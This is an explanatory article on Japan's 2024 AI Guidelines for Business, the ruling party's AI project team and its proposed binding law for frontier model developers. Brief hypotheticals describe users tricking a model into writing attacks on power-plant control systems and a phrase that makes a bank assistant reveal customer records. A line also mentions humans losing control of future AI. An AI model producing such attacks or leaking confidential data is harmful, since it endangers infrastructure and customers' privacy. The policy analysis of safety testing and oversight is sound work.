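# The LDP AI Project Team and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

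## The guidelines and the party team, 2023 to early 2024

The AI Guidelines for Business are guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is in charge of telecommunications policy, published them on 19 April 2024. They cover everyone who deals with AI in the course of business, including public bodies, and carry no legal penalty. Rules that organisations are asked to follow without the threat of a penalty are known as soft law, as opposed to hard law, which the state lays down in statute and can enforce.

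While the ministries were drafting the guidelines, a policy group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) was working on the same subject. The group, called the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, is a party body and cannot make law. It came to support the guidelines, but it also came to want a small amount of hard law for the riskiest AI models.

### The project team

The LDP formed the team in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, with Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, as chair. The team belongs to the party's Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, which is under the Policy Research Council, as shown on the title page of the party's digital policy programme, *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023). The LDP settles its policies in the council, and by long custom the cabinet also lets the council review government bills before they go to the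 Diet, Japan's parliament. A proposal approved by the council does not bind a ministry, but it represents the party's position, and the ministry will need the party's votes to pass its bills.

The team's first white paper, from April 2023, took this route. *AI web3 White Paper*, by nishio, reproduces a translation of the party's news item. Taira announced that the council had approved the paper and one on blockchain-based internet services from a second team he chaired, and that both were "now LDP policies". The two teams handed them to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his office on 9 May 2023.

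Ministry officials also briefed the party frequently. An annex to the LDP team's white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), lists 33 meetings between April 2023 and March 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at the first. In May, July, November and December 2023, MIC officials reported on international AI talks, and METI officials came in July to discuss the shortage of computing power. The team could therefore question officials about work still in progress.

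In its 2023 white paper, the team asked the government only to consider legal regulation. Its other recommendations included a new national strategy, a central body to direct AI policy and a stronger base for developing AI. A year later, the team went further and asked the government to legislate for models that pose extremely large risks.

The LDP later called the 2023 white paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI and wrote that the government had carried out most of its proposals. It is hard to tell how much the paper contributed to some of the results the party lists, such as the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts. The council first met on 11 May 2023, two days after the handover to Kishida, so the government must have been preparing it already. The paper may still have helped, since it had been public since April.

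The team's urgent recommendation of December 2023 is more closely linked to government action. A month earlier, around the time of the AI Safety Summit in Britain, the United Kingdom and the United States had announced institutes to study the safety of advanced AI. By the party's account, the Japanese government followed the recommendation when it set up its own AI Safety Institute (AISI), the third in the world and the first in Asia. AISI opened on 14 February 2024. It researches AI safety and develops standards for evaluating it, so the recommendation produced a source of expertise but did not settle whether Japan should adopt binding rules.

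### Three guidelines become one

Before 2024, Japanese companies looking for official advice on AI had three sets of guidelines from two ministries. MIC issued the AI R&D Guidelines in 2017 and the AI Utilization Guidelines in 2019. METI issued the Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which reached version 1.1 in 2022. All three predated the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

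METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024) traces the merger to 26 May 2023, when the AI Strategy Council, led by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, published a tentative summary of AI issues and said the existing guidelines needed revision. METI and MIC, each working with a panel of experts, took a first draft to the council in December.

The ministries announced a public consultation on 19 January 2024 and accepted comments from 20 January to 19 February. They received 3,947 opinions, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024). *安全・安心なＡＩ利活用環境整備について* (Ogura, 2024), an MIC official's slides on the safe use of AI, attributes the comments to 1,002 individuals and 47 organisations, including Google, SoftBank, the business federation Keidanren and the US Chamber of Commerce.

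About 60% of the comments concerned copyright. Many people objected that developers could train AI on creators' work without permission, or that AI could imitate a living artist's style. The ministries responded by writing compliance with intellectual property law into the guidelines as a baseline. Around a fifth of the comments asked for clearer or fuller text. The remaining fifth dealt with AI policy in general, with some supporting a soft-law approach and others opposing any use of generative AI. Because most comments were about other subjects, the consultation is poor evidence of what the public thought about voluntary rules.

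The expert panels met jointly on 14 March to review the results. The ministries had planned to publish the guidelines that month, but they released version 1.0 on 19 April, the same day they reported it to the AI Strategy Council.

### Roles, principles and risk

The guidelines divide businesses by what they do with AI. MIC and METI's *Outline of the draft "AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024) describes three roles, which version 1.0 kept:

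- An AI developer collects and prepares data, trains a model and tests it.
- An AI provider builds the model into a system or service, supplies it to others and supports its operation.
- An AI business user uses the system or service in its own work, in the way the developer and provider intended.

Under the guidelines, a company that trains a language model is a developer, a software firm that turns the model into a customer-service assistant is a provider, and a bank that uses the assistant to answer its customers is a business user. The guidelines do not cover the bank's customers or the people and firms that supplied the training data.

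The main text covers the aims and principles, and a much longer appendix gives methods, worked examples and a checklist. The aims are three values from the government's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Of the ten common principles, each business is expected to act on seven itself: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. Businesses are expected to pursue the other three (education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation) together with the rest of society.

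Some of the principles are quite specific. Under transparency, businesses should tell the people affected that AI is in use, how the data was collected and labelled, and what the system can and cannot do. Under fairness, they should consider bringing in human judgment at suitable points instead of leaving a decision to the AI alone. Much of this comes with a qualifier such as "reasonable" or "technically feasible", which each business interprets for its own case.

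The guidelines are risk-based, meaning that a business should match its precautions to the size and likelihood of the harm. It analyses its risks, sets goals, designs a system of controls, runs it, evaluates the results and starts again as circumstances change, with senior management in charge throughout. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in May 2024, is also called risk-based, but it sorts AI uses into four levels of risk, sets rules for each and bans the top level. MIC's *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) notes that the most serious violations can cost a company 35 million euros or 7% of annual turnover. Under the Japanese guidelines, a business judges the risk of its own system and does not need any authority to agree.

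### Advanced systems and the Hiroshima AI Process

One part of the guidelines applies only to the most advanced AI systems, which the ministries define as including the leading foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications) and generative AI systems. The text of that part comes largely from the Hiroshima AI Process, talks that the leaders of the G7 (seven large advanced economies) called for at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, when Japan held the presidency.

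On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December the G7 extended the principles to everyone involved with such systems, where each one applies, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary guide. The G7 let each member choose whether to put the principles and code into law or rely on self-regulation, and Japan chose guidelines.

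METI and MIC put the twelve principles into the part of the guidelines common to all businesses that handle advanced systems, and also directed developers to the code. Developers should look for risks before release and for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards. They should share information about incidents with other companies and governments, protect their systems against intruders and insiders, and, where the technology allows, mark AI-generated content so people can recognise it. In the ministries' English outline of the draft, businesses are to "comply" with the twelve points "to the appropriate extent". No statute requires this, although the word "comply" suggests a legal duty.

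The third point, for example, calls on developers to publish an advanced system's capabilities, its limits, and its suitable and unsuitable uses. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model often gives wrong drug doses. Under this point, it should say so publicly and warn people against using the model for prescribing. If it releases the model and says nothing, no ministry can use the guidelines to order disclosure, fine the company or take the model off the market. A provider that wants to follow the guidelines might press the developer for the information before signing a contract, but this commercial pressure is weak if the developer has few competitors.

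Existing law applies whether or not a company follows the guidelines. A company that mishandles personal data while training a model can break the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, and it must also comply with copyright law and the statutes that govern its industry. But existing statutes left some gaps. For example, they imposed no general duty to publish a model's known weaknesses.

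### Why the ministries chose soft law

The ministries chose a goal-based approach, setting out what businesses should achieve and leaving them to work out how. The English text of the guidelines that MIC published for version 1.1, in 2025, gives their reasons. Japan has a falling birth rate and an ageing population, and it looks to AI to make up for a shrinking workforce. Laws take time to write and bring into force, and the technology changes in the meantime. Detailed obligations might also discourage innovation.

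The first is a reason to want more AI, and it supports soft law only if binding rules would slow adoption. The argument from delay is stronger. The ministries took just under eleven months to go from the council's call for revision to version 1.0, whereas the EU had been discussing its AI Act since 2020. The guidelines have also been easy to revise. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) is dated 31 March 2026, less than two years after the first version.

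But the argument is strongest against detailed technical rules. A statute that named a particular test or model size could be out of date within a year. A short general duty, such as publishing a system's known limits, would go out of date much more slowly, and the details could be left to standards that are easier to change. The ministries' argument is compatible with a law of that kind, and people close to the project team were drafting one while the consultation was still open.

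### The briefings of January and March 2024

METI and MIC briefed the project team on the guidelines twice before publication, while the ministries could still change the text. The first briefing was on 26 January 2024, six days after the consultation opened, and the Cabinet Office spoke about AISI at the same meeting. The second was on 13 March, the day before the expert panels met to discuss the public comments. The party's meeting list gives only topics and speakers, so it is unclear whether the members asked for any changes.

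The two projects also seem to have shared some authors. MIC's summary of the joint meeting of 14 March 2024 lists Okada, Koyano and Tonomura, by surname only, among the members of the ministries' working group on the guidelines. Lawyers with the same three surnames belonged to a volunteer working group attached to the project team. On 16 February, between the two briefings, that volunteer group presented the team with an outline for a binding law on AI.

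## The February 2024 case for binding duties on frontier developers

The lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano wrote the outline with Naoto Ikegai, a professor of law at Hitotsubashi University. They presented it on 16 February 2024, three days before the consultation on the guidelines closed. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024), a set of 19 slides, outlines a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)" in headings and short notes, without draft articles.

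The day before the presentation, the newspaper Nikkei had reported that the LDP would propose a law on generative AI within 2024. The law would include penalties for foundation model developers such as OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*. The draft came from volunteers attached to a party team, and the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai correctly called it a private proposal in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024). Some readers took it for official policy, including the law firm DLA Piper, which told its clients in *Understanding AI Regulations in Japan* (2024) that the government had disclosed it. The project team endorsed the draft's "concept" that April in the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024).

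The draft basic law was much narrower than the guidelines. Its duties would apply only to developers of frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the most advanced models of their day. It was not aimed at small models or start-ups.

### What other countries were doing

Tonomura and colleagues began with a gap in Japanese law. Existing statutes covered many uses of AI, but the Hiroshima AI Process, which covered the developers and providers behind those uses, was not binding in Japan. They asked whether frontier models needed a law of their own. They thought the EU, the United States and China were all moving towards binding law, while Japan relied mainly on the guidelines.

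The EU was their best example. Its institutions had agreed on the main points of the AI Act in December 2023. The act would require developers of foundation models to meet transparency rules and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society, would also have to assess and reduce that risk. The authors also cited the act's maximum fines, which apply only to the most serious violations. But the EU had not yet adopted the act, and the authors expected it to take effect up to two years after adoption.

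The American example was weaker. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound federal agencies and created no penalties for companies, as the authors acknowledged. They pointed instead to a rule that the Department of Commerce had proposed on 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which was still open for comment. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check and report on their customers. These companies rent out computing power for training models and need not develop any themselves.

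The February 2024 case for binding duties also seems to confuse two American measures. It linked the cloud rule to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. But the rule implemented Trump's 2021 *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Biden's order did use the Defense Production Act, to seek reports from developers of large general-purpose models. In a 2024 comparison, Japan's Cabinet Office described the American approach as based on soft law, with hard law for particular purposes. That description is more accurate than one of a general move to hard law. Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the cloud rule's identity checks, but in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* they advised the bureau to hold back the parts on monitoring AI models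 until allies had agreed to adopt similar rules.

China already had binding rules. From August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI required providers to prevent discrimination when designing algorithms and generating models. A company whose model could shape public opinion or mobilise people had to assess the model's safety and submit the results. Officials could inspect and penalise companies. But these measures regulate AI services offered to users, and the duty to submit an assessment depends on a model's influence over the public, so a very capable model with little public influence might not need one.

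Japan was not yet the only one of the four without hard law for frontier developers. The EU was close to adopting some, China regulated AI services, and the United States relied mostly on promises from companies, together with some reporting. Regulation in other countries is only a modest reason for Japan to regulate too. The February 2024 case also had a better reason, which was what might go wrong in Japan without a law.

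### Two risk scenarios

In the first scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process and similar frameworks develops a frontier model, and a service that uses the model becomes available in Japan. The government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data, security or handling of information, so it cannot assess the risk. Tonomura and colleagues warned that this could seriously endanger Japan's economic security.

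In the second scenario, the model comes from a large American company that normally follows the Hiroshima code and voluntarily gives the Japanese government some information. When an incident occurs, the company deals first with the American and European authorities, which can compel it to answer, and gives them the details. The Japanese government gets less information, and gets it later, while the damage spreads.

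Suppose a developer discovers that users can trick its model into writing working attacks on a control system common in power plants. Japanese officials would want to know at once which versions of the model are affected and whether the developer's fix works, but under the guidelines they could only request this information.

No past case was given for either scenario, so both are predictions. The first is plausible, since a company that has made no promises to the G7 has little reason to open its records to a G7 government. The second depends on foreign regulators having strong powers, which American regulators mostly lacked in February 2024. European regulators would gain such powers once the AI Act applied. Even then, a Japanese law might not change whom the company calls first, but it would give Japan a right to an answer. The draft would have let officials demand a report when an incident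 occurred.

### Whether Japan could bind a foreign developer

Both scenarios involve foreign companies, so the proposal would achieve little if Japan could regulate only its own. The draft is modeled on an existing Japanese law that applies to companies abroad. The *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (Japanese Law Translation, 2020) lets METI designate large online platforms, which must then disclose their terms and report every year. The designated companies listed in METI's *Digital Platforms* include Google LLC and Meta Platforms in the United States and, since June 2025, TikTok Pte. in Singapore. If METI cannot deliver documents to a company abroad, it can post a notice on its notice board, which takes legal effect after six weeks.

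Japan has since done the same under two other laws. The competition authority designated Google LLC and Apple Inc. under a law on smartphone software, according to The Nation's *Japan FTC to Regulate Google, Apple under New Smartphone Law* (2025). A month later, MIC designated Google, Meta, TikTok and X Corp. under a law on online content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued order designating large-scale specific telecommunications*. Japan could therefore almost certainly designate a foreign AI developer under a statute.

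Making the developer obey is harder. The platform companies have large businesses in Japan and good reason to keep them. The same is true of an American AI developer with many Japanese customers, so a law could work fairly well in the second scenario. The company in the first scenario might have no office, staff or assets in Japan. The government could designate the company and post the notice, but would struggle to collect a fine, and inspectors could not simply enter an office overseas. Atsumi & Sakai pointed out that the draft also did not provide for banning a model because of its content. If the company had released its model for anyone to download, Japanese firms could keep using it whatever the developer did.

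One partial remedy is to require a local contact. METI's guidelines under the platform law include the appointment of a manager in Japan. South Korea later went further for AI. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, larger overseas providers with no Korean address must have a domestic representative, who is responsible for safety reports. The Japanese draft contained no similar requirement. The proposed law would have worked best on companies that were already fairly likely to cooperate, and worst on the unknown company described first in the draft.

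### Designation and the seven duties

The draft basic law had five parts. The first would commit the state to promoting AI, for example through research subsidies, training, partnerships with companies and a stronger AISI. The other four would regulate frontier developers.

The state would designate developers whose foundation models met certain criteria of scale and purpose, and only those developers would have duties under the law. They would have to set up the staff, procedures and systems needed to do seven things.

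The seven duties come from promises that AI companies had made to the American government. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the promises, listed as eight commitments. Seven companies made them in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, had joined that September.

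In the table, "red-teaming" means testers deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful, and "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

| US voluntary commitment, 2023 | Duty in the draft basic law | What the authors changed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security | Safety testing by the company and outsiders for AI in especially high-risk areas | Testing limited to especially high-risk areas |
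| Work toward sharing information on risks among companies and governments | Share risk information among companies and government | A duty to share, instead of to "work toward" sharing |
| Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights | Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished weights | No mention of insiders |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | Detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties | No mention of rewards for people who report them |
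| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks | A way to notify users that generative AI is in use | Notice to users, with no mention of marks in the content |
| Publish capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Publish capabilities, limits and similar information | No mention of fairness and bias |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | Promote research on societal risks | No mention of bias and privacy |
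| Develop frontier AI to address society's greatest challenges | None | Left out |

The draft omitted the commitment to work on problems such as climate change and cancer, without explanation. This commitment would have been hard to enforce, since almost any developer could argue that its products help society, and the first part of the draft already made the use of AI for social problems a task for the state.

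Most of the draft's content was familiar to the 15 companies that had signed the White House commitments. Turning those commitments into law was also broadly consistent with how the White House had presented them, as a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The draft would still have changed a good deal. The White House commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any released by mid-2023, whereas the Japanese state would have decided which developers its law covered. It could also have designated a Japanese company that had promised the White House nothing. A company willing to promise outside testing may not want a law that requires it, and the software industry group BSA (2024) made that objection to the draft in April.

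### Standards, reports and penalties

The law would state the seven duties only in general terms. Each developer, or an industry association, would then write and publish detailed standards or codes of conduct, which might specify how often a company runs red-team tests or how strong its cybersecurity must be. This is co-regulation, which METI's *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* describes as a fixed overall framework with the details left to companies' voluntary initiatives.

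In *AI 規正論*, Fumio Shimpo of Keio University had already proposed a statute backed by technical standards, a new AI regulatory commission and a system for certifying AI products. His plan covered AI systems in general, from research to sale. The five authors applied a similar combination to a few developers and left out the commission.

Co-regulation addresses the ministries' objection that legislation is slow, since an industry body can revise a test without going back to the Diet. But companies may set themselves easy tests, especially as the draft would have allowed a single developer to write its own standard. A developer could, for instance, define adequate testing as one week of work by its own staff and one outside consultant. Government reviewers would have to catch weak standards like this, and would need enough expertise to recognise them.

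Tonomura and colleagues proposed four means of supervision:

1. Designated developers would report regularly on how they were meeting the seven duties, either to the state or to a third party such as AISI.
2. The state would review the reports. It could ask companies, users and other interested parties for their views.
3. It would publish the results of its review and could, in some cases, call on a developer to correct a problem.
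4. If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further reports and inspect its premises.

Most of this follows the platform law, under which companies submit an annual report with a self-evaluation and METI publishes an assessment after hearing from others, including users and academics. In both cases, companies face pressure from publicity before they face any penalty.

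The slides give two versions of which breaches would lead to surcharges and criminal penalties. The slide on supervision refers to breaches of "reporting duties and orders", while the one-page summary at the end refers to "duties and orders", which would include the seven duties themselves. Among outside lawyers, Atsumi & Sakai described the narrower version and DLA Piper the broader one.

If a designated developer skipped outside safety tests and truthfully reported that it had done so, the state could penalise it immediately under the broader wording. Under the narrower wording, the developer would have fulfilled its duty to report, and the state could penalise it only if it then refused an order to run the tests.

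The platform law is closer to the narrower version, and in one respect weaker. METI can order a platform to disclose its terms and can seek a fine if the platform disobeys. But if a platform neglects the procedures and systems it is supposed to set up, METI can only make a recommendation and publicise it. Most of the seven duties concern procedures and systems of this kind, so they would have carried no penalty if the Diet had copied the platform law closely.

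### What the authors left open

The proposal left many points for further discussion, including basic ones such as whether regulating the developers of foundation models was necessary and legally acceptable at all. It also left open the starting date, whether to certify developers, and whether to make their reports public. Four other open points would have largely determined how strong the law was.

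They suggested setting the threshold by a model's scale and purpose, judged by its number of parameters (weights), its training data and whether it was for general use, but gave no figures. Later measures elsewhere used computing power. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies to developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over 100 million dollars on computing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, South Korea's draft rules cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Japan's platform law leaves its thresholds to a Cabinet Order, which the government can change without a vote in the Diet.

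**Notification or unilateral designation.** The February 2024 proposal left open whether the state would designate developers on its own initiative or require them to come forward first. It also left open whether the state would need powers to investigate in the first case, and whether it should punish companies that stayed silent in the second. DLA Piper wrongly treated notification as settled. The platform law uses both methods. Large platforms must notify METI, which can also investigate before it designates them. Notification would matter even more for AI because often only the developer knows how it trained a model, whereas METI can estimate a shopping site's sales from outside.

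**Geographic reach.** The authors asked whether to limit the law to models used in services offered in Japan. A law limited this way would still cover both of their scenarios, but it would exclude a Japanese developer that sold only abroad and perhaps a powerful model that a company kept for its own use. In May 2024 Nikkei reported that the government was considering rules for both domestic and foreign companies, according to Allan (2024, *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says*).

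The proposal did not specify the size of fines or which breaches would be crimes. The two laws it drew on set very different maximum fines. Under the platform law, a company can be fined at most one million yen for disobeying an order, which was less than 7,000 dollars at the exchange rate of early 2024. A large AI developer would hardly notice a fine of that size, and would have more to fear from a published finding that it had broken the law. A fine on the EU's scale would be a serious cost even for the largest companies, but much harder to reconcile with the LDP's wish to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.

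## The April 2024 plan for guidelines and law together

The project team published its second white paper on 11 April 2024, about eight weeks after the volunteers presented the draft basic law and eight days before the ministries released the guidelines. In a short part headed "Appropriate Governance", the team made four recommendations:

1. Businesses should keep assessing and reducing their own risks under the guidelines, and this voluntary work should be the basis of AI governance in Japan. The guidelines should reach a wide range of industries and change along with technology and business.
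2. The government should create the minimum legal framework needed for AI models with extremely large risks, taking account of the ideas in the draft basic law.
3. The government should study and clarify which models the framework would cover and what duties it would impose, in light of developments abroad and the Hiroshima AI Process.
4. The government should consider whether to revise existing laws in fields where an AI malfunction could do great harm, such as medicine, finance and automated driving.

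In the Japanese text, the team described the guidelines as forthcoming and urged the government to finish and publish them promptly. The English summary, dated the same day, omits that request and includes only a call to disseminate the guidelines, so an English reader could easily conclude that they were already published. The team knew roughly what it was endorsing, since the ministries had briefed it twice.

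### How firmly the team asked for a law

The white paper's wording on hard law becomes firmer as the paper goes on. In the opening chapter, the team wrote that Japan needed to consider minimum regulation of AI with extremely large risks. At the start of the safety chapter, it wanted such regulation "as necessary", depending on the risks and on what other countries did. In the governance part, it called minimum legal duties on safety and transparency necessary and recommended that the government create the framework for them.

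The recommendation probably matters most, because it is what the team asked the government to do. But the team also asked for more study of the law's scope and duties, and set no deadline for the study or the law.

The team's support for the draft basic law was also limited. Its endorsement used the phrase *kangaekata-tō*, roughly "the thinking and so on", which the English summary translates as "concept". The team attached the volunteers' one-page outline, labelled as such, as an annex. That page has the broader of the draft's two penalty clauses, but attaching it did not commit the team to that clause. The endorsement clearly covered a few binding duties for developers of the riskiest models, but it is less clear whether it covered the draft's system of designation, privately written standards or criminal penalties.

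### Why the team wanted both

Like the ministries, the team favoured soft law mainly because fixed rules might lag behind AI. The team also wanted everyone who developed or used AI to understand the technology better.

The team based its case for adding hard law on the size of the possible harm and on secrecy. It wrote that AI was taking on important roles in society and so must not be a black box in some situations. Voluntary disclosure cannot guarantee such transparency.

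The white paper lists dangers including false outputs, fraud with faked voices and videos, system-wide failures in finance, medicine and transport, and the possibility, raised by experts, that people could lose control of future AI. A law for a few frontier developers would do little about some of these. For example, a fraudster can fake a voice with a small model. The case for such a law is stronger for weaknesses in a widely used model, since many services may share them and often only the developer can correct them at the source.

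The team also argued that regulation could encourage people to use AI. It reported that organisations were holding back from generative AI partly because they worried about its risks and about breaking the rules. A new law could reassure them about the risks, but it could also give them more rules to worry about. The argument is stronger for a law like the draft, which would give most companies no new duties, than for a general AI law. The white paper gives no data on the size of either effect.

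### One model, three companies

The guidelines, the draft law and the existing laws for particular industries would have applied to different companies in different ways. The table and the example after it return to the model developer, the software firm and the bank with its customer-service assistant. Both are inferences, since neither the team nor the volunteers worked through such a case.

| Company | Guidelines (voluntary) | Draft basic law (proposed) | Law in force in 2024 |
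|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test for risks, publish the model's limits, share information about incidents | If designated, the seven duties, regular reports and possible inspections | Data protection and copyright law, with no general duty to publish weaknesses |
| Software firm | Manage the assistant's risks and explain what it can and cannot do | None, unless the firm was itself a designated developer | Data protection and copyright law, plus approval for products such as medical devices |
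| Bank | Use the assistant as intended, tell customers that it is AI, consider where staff should decide | None | Data protection law and banking supervision |

Suppose an outside researcher discovers that a phrase makes the model reveal confidential text it has been given, including the bank's customer records. Under the guidelines, the developer should investigate and share what it learns, the software firm should protect the assistant against the phrase, and the bank should stop giving the assistant customer records until the problem is fixed.

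Data protection law would require the bank to keep its customers' data secure, whichever supplier caused the leak. The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, could also question the bank. But the bank may know very little about the model, and the agency does not supervise the model's developer.

The draft law would have helped with this last problem. A designated developer would need a system for receiving the researcher's report and for sharing information about the risk with companies and the government. After an incident, officials could demand a report and inspect the developer's premises. The bank would benefit if the information reached it in time. That would depend on the detailed standards, since the draft set no deadline for warnings and did not specify which companies should get them.

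Existing legal restrictions on AI also depend heavily on what a company uses it for. The government's AI Strategy Team surveyed these restrictions a month after the white paper, in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). It found no special regulation of generative AI in call centres, apart from the security guidelines of particular industries, so few specific rules would apply to the bank's assistant. Companies that finance customers' purchases, however, could use AI to estimate how much a customer could afford to repay, but not methods likely to cause unfair discrimination.

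The rules would be much stricter if the software firm used the same model in a high-risk medical device. The firm could not sell the device until the health minister had approved it, after a review that drew on clinical trial data. A doctor would remain responsible for the final diagnosis. Similarly, an automated car needs approval that its driving system meets safety standards under the conditions it was designed for. These laws can apply even to a small model if it is used in a dangerous product, whereas the draft law would have applied to a very large model before anyone had decided what to use it for.

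The white paper's fourth recommendation could lead to stricter or looser laws of this kind. In the chapter on safety, the team was concerned about harm from malfunctions. In the chapter on competitiveness, it asked the government to clarify the laws that limit AI services in fields such as medicine and legal advice, so that businesses would not hold back, and to allow trials where necessary. A month later, the party's digital headquarters emphasized business in *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), writing that industry laws and other rules must not discourage innovators.

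### Who would write the standards

The team wanted each industry to build on the guidelines, which seem an obvious basis for the private standards in the draft law. But companies or their associations would write those standards, not the ministries that wrote the guidelines. When Tonomura and colleagues named models for the details, they listed the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and related guidance, but not the Japanese guidelines.

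The guidelines would also have needed a good deal of work before an inspector could use them, because of qualifiers such as "reasonable". An industry body could have kept the guidelines' list of topics and added specific requirements, such as which attacks to try and how soon to report a serious flaw. Neither the volunteers nor the team proposed that following the guidelines should count as obeying the law, though a developer that already followed them might have hoped for such a rule.

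AISI could have supplied some of the missing detail. The team asked it to study red-teaming and other safety-testing methods, and to consider how third-party audits should work, but did not connect this work to the standards in the draft law. The AI Strategy Team came closer to doing so in May, when it suggested that a statute could set the basic duties while AISI or a similar body worked out the details with companies.

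### Which models posed an extremely large risk

The white paper does not define an extremely large risk. The volunteers' test of scale and purpose would be easier to apply, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The team observed that Japan and other countries were trying to compete with small, capable models and combinations of models. If they succeeded, a threshold based on size would miss some of the models that mattered.

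The AI Strategy Team's paper gives the thresholds then in use abroad. The EU's stricter rules for general-purpose models would apply from 10²⁵ calculations in training, while the American reporting duty began at 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, had reportedly taken about 2 × 10²⁵, so Japan would have covered it by copying the European threshold but not the American one.

BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM, objected to the approach itself. In comments on the draft dated 11 April, it advised caution about defining frontier models and creating duties for them, because the technology was still changing. It wanted the law to concentrate on high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It also asked the volunteers to apply the duty to test to high-risk uses rather than "high-risk areas." Medicine, for example, includes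 software that arranges a doctor's appointments, which poses little risk, and software that decides whether a patient qualifies for treatment, which may pose a great deal.

This is a good argument against regulating every AI product in a hospital or a bank, but a weaker one against the draft's main purpose. A model that helps people write cyberattacks is dangerous because of what it can do, and its developer may not learn of a harmful use until it has done damage. The team's plan addressed both concerns, with industry laws for dangerous uses and a new law for dangerous models.

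### Overlapping duties

The division was less clear for companies with more than one role. A frontier developer that sold its own assistant directly to banks, for example, would also be a provider. It would have duties under the draft law for the model, and the guidelines would apply to both the model and the assistant. If it also sold a medical device, it would need the health minister's approval.

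The software firm could be a harder case if it trained the developer's model further on banking documents. The volunteers' map of existing rules grouped those who train models with those who develop them, so the firm might count as a developer too. It would probably have been too small to designate, but the draft did not settle who would be responsible for a fault that appeared only after the extra training.

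A leak of customer records could also involve several authorities. The bank might have to report it to the Personal Information Protection Commission and answer questions from the Financial Services Agency. The developer might have to report it to whichever body supervised the new law. The team did not propose a lead authority or a single form for such reports.

BSA warned about this in general terms. It wanted any new law to fill gaps without duplicating duties under existing law. It also argued that regulating foundation model developers might not be enough, because the companies that use AI know more about its effects on consumers. It therefore wanted each company's duties to match its role, as they already did in the guidelines.

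### Reactions from lawyers and industry

Early legal commentary was fairly favourable. In February, before the white paper, the law firm Atsumi & Sakai saw the guidelines and the draft as part of an effort to adjust rules as technology and risks changed, without setting very strict rules in advance. The firm was therefore not commenting on the team's final plan.

BSA supported the draft's aims and welcomed the role it gave companies, but wanted to weaken several of its duties. It feared that broad reporting would overwhelm regulators with documents and expose trade secrets. It argued that officials should explain why they needed information, keep it confidential and let developers withhold trade secrets. But if developers could decide what was secret, they might withhold details that officials needed after an incident.

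The sharpest disagreement was over outside testing. BSA asked the volunteers not to require it and to rely instead on a company's own staff, who could be independent of the team that built the system. Two of BSA's members, IBM and Adobe, had already promised the White House that they would use outside testing. BSA had a stronger point about audits, because there were few agreed standards for auditing AI and two auditors could judge the same system quite differently. This is a reason to develop standards before requiring audits, and AISI could have done some of that work.

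BSA's comments bear the same date as the white paper, so the white paper cannot be a considered reply to them. The team's positions still met some of BSA's objections. The team wanted to keep binding duties to a minimum, and it asked the government to study their scope and follow international discussions. It leaned away from BSA's view on outside checks, asking AISI to consider how third-party audits should work.

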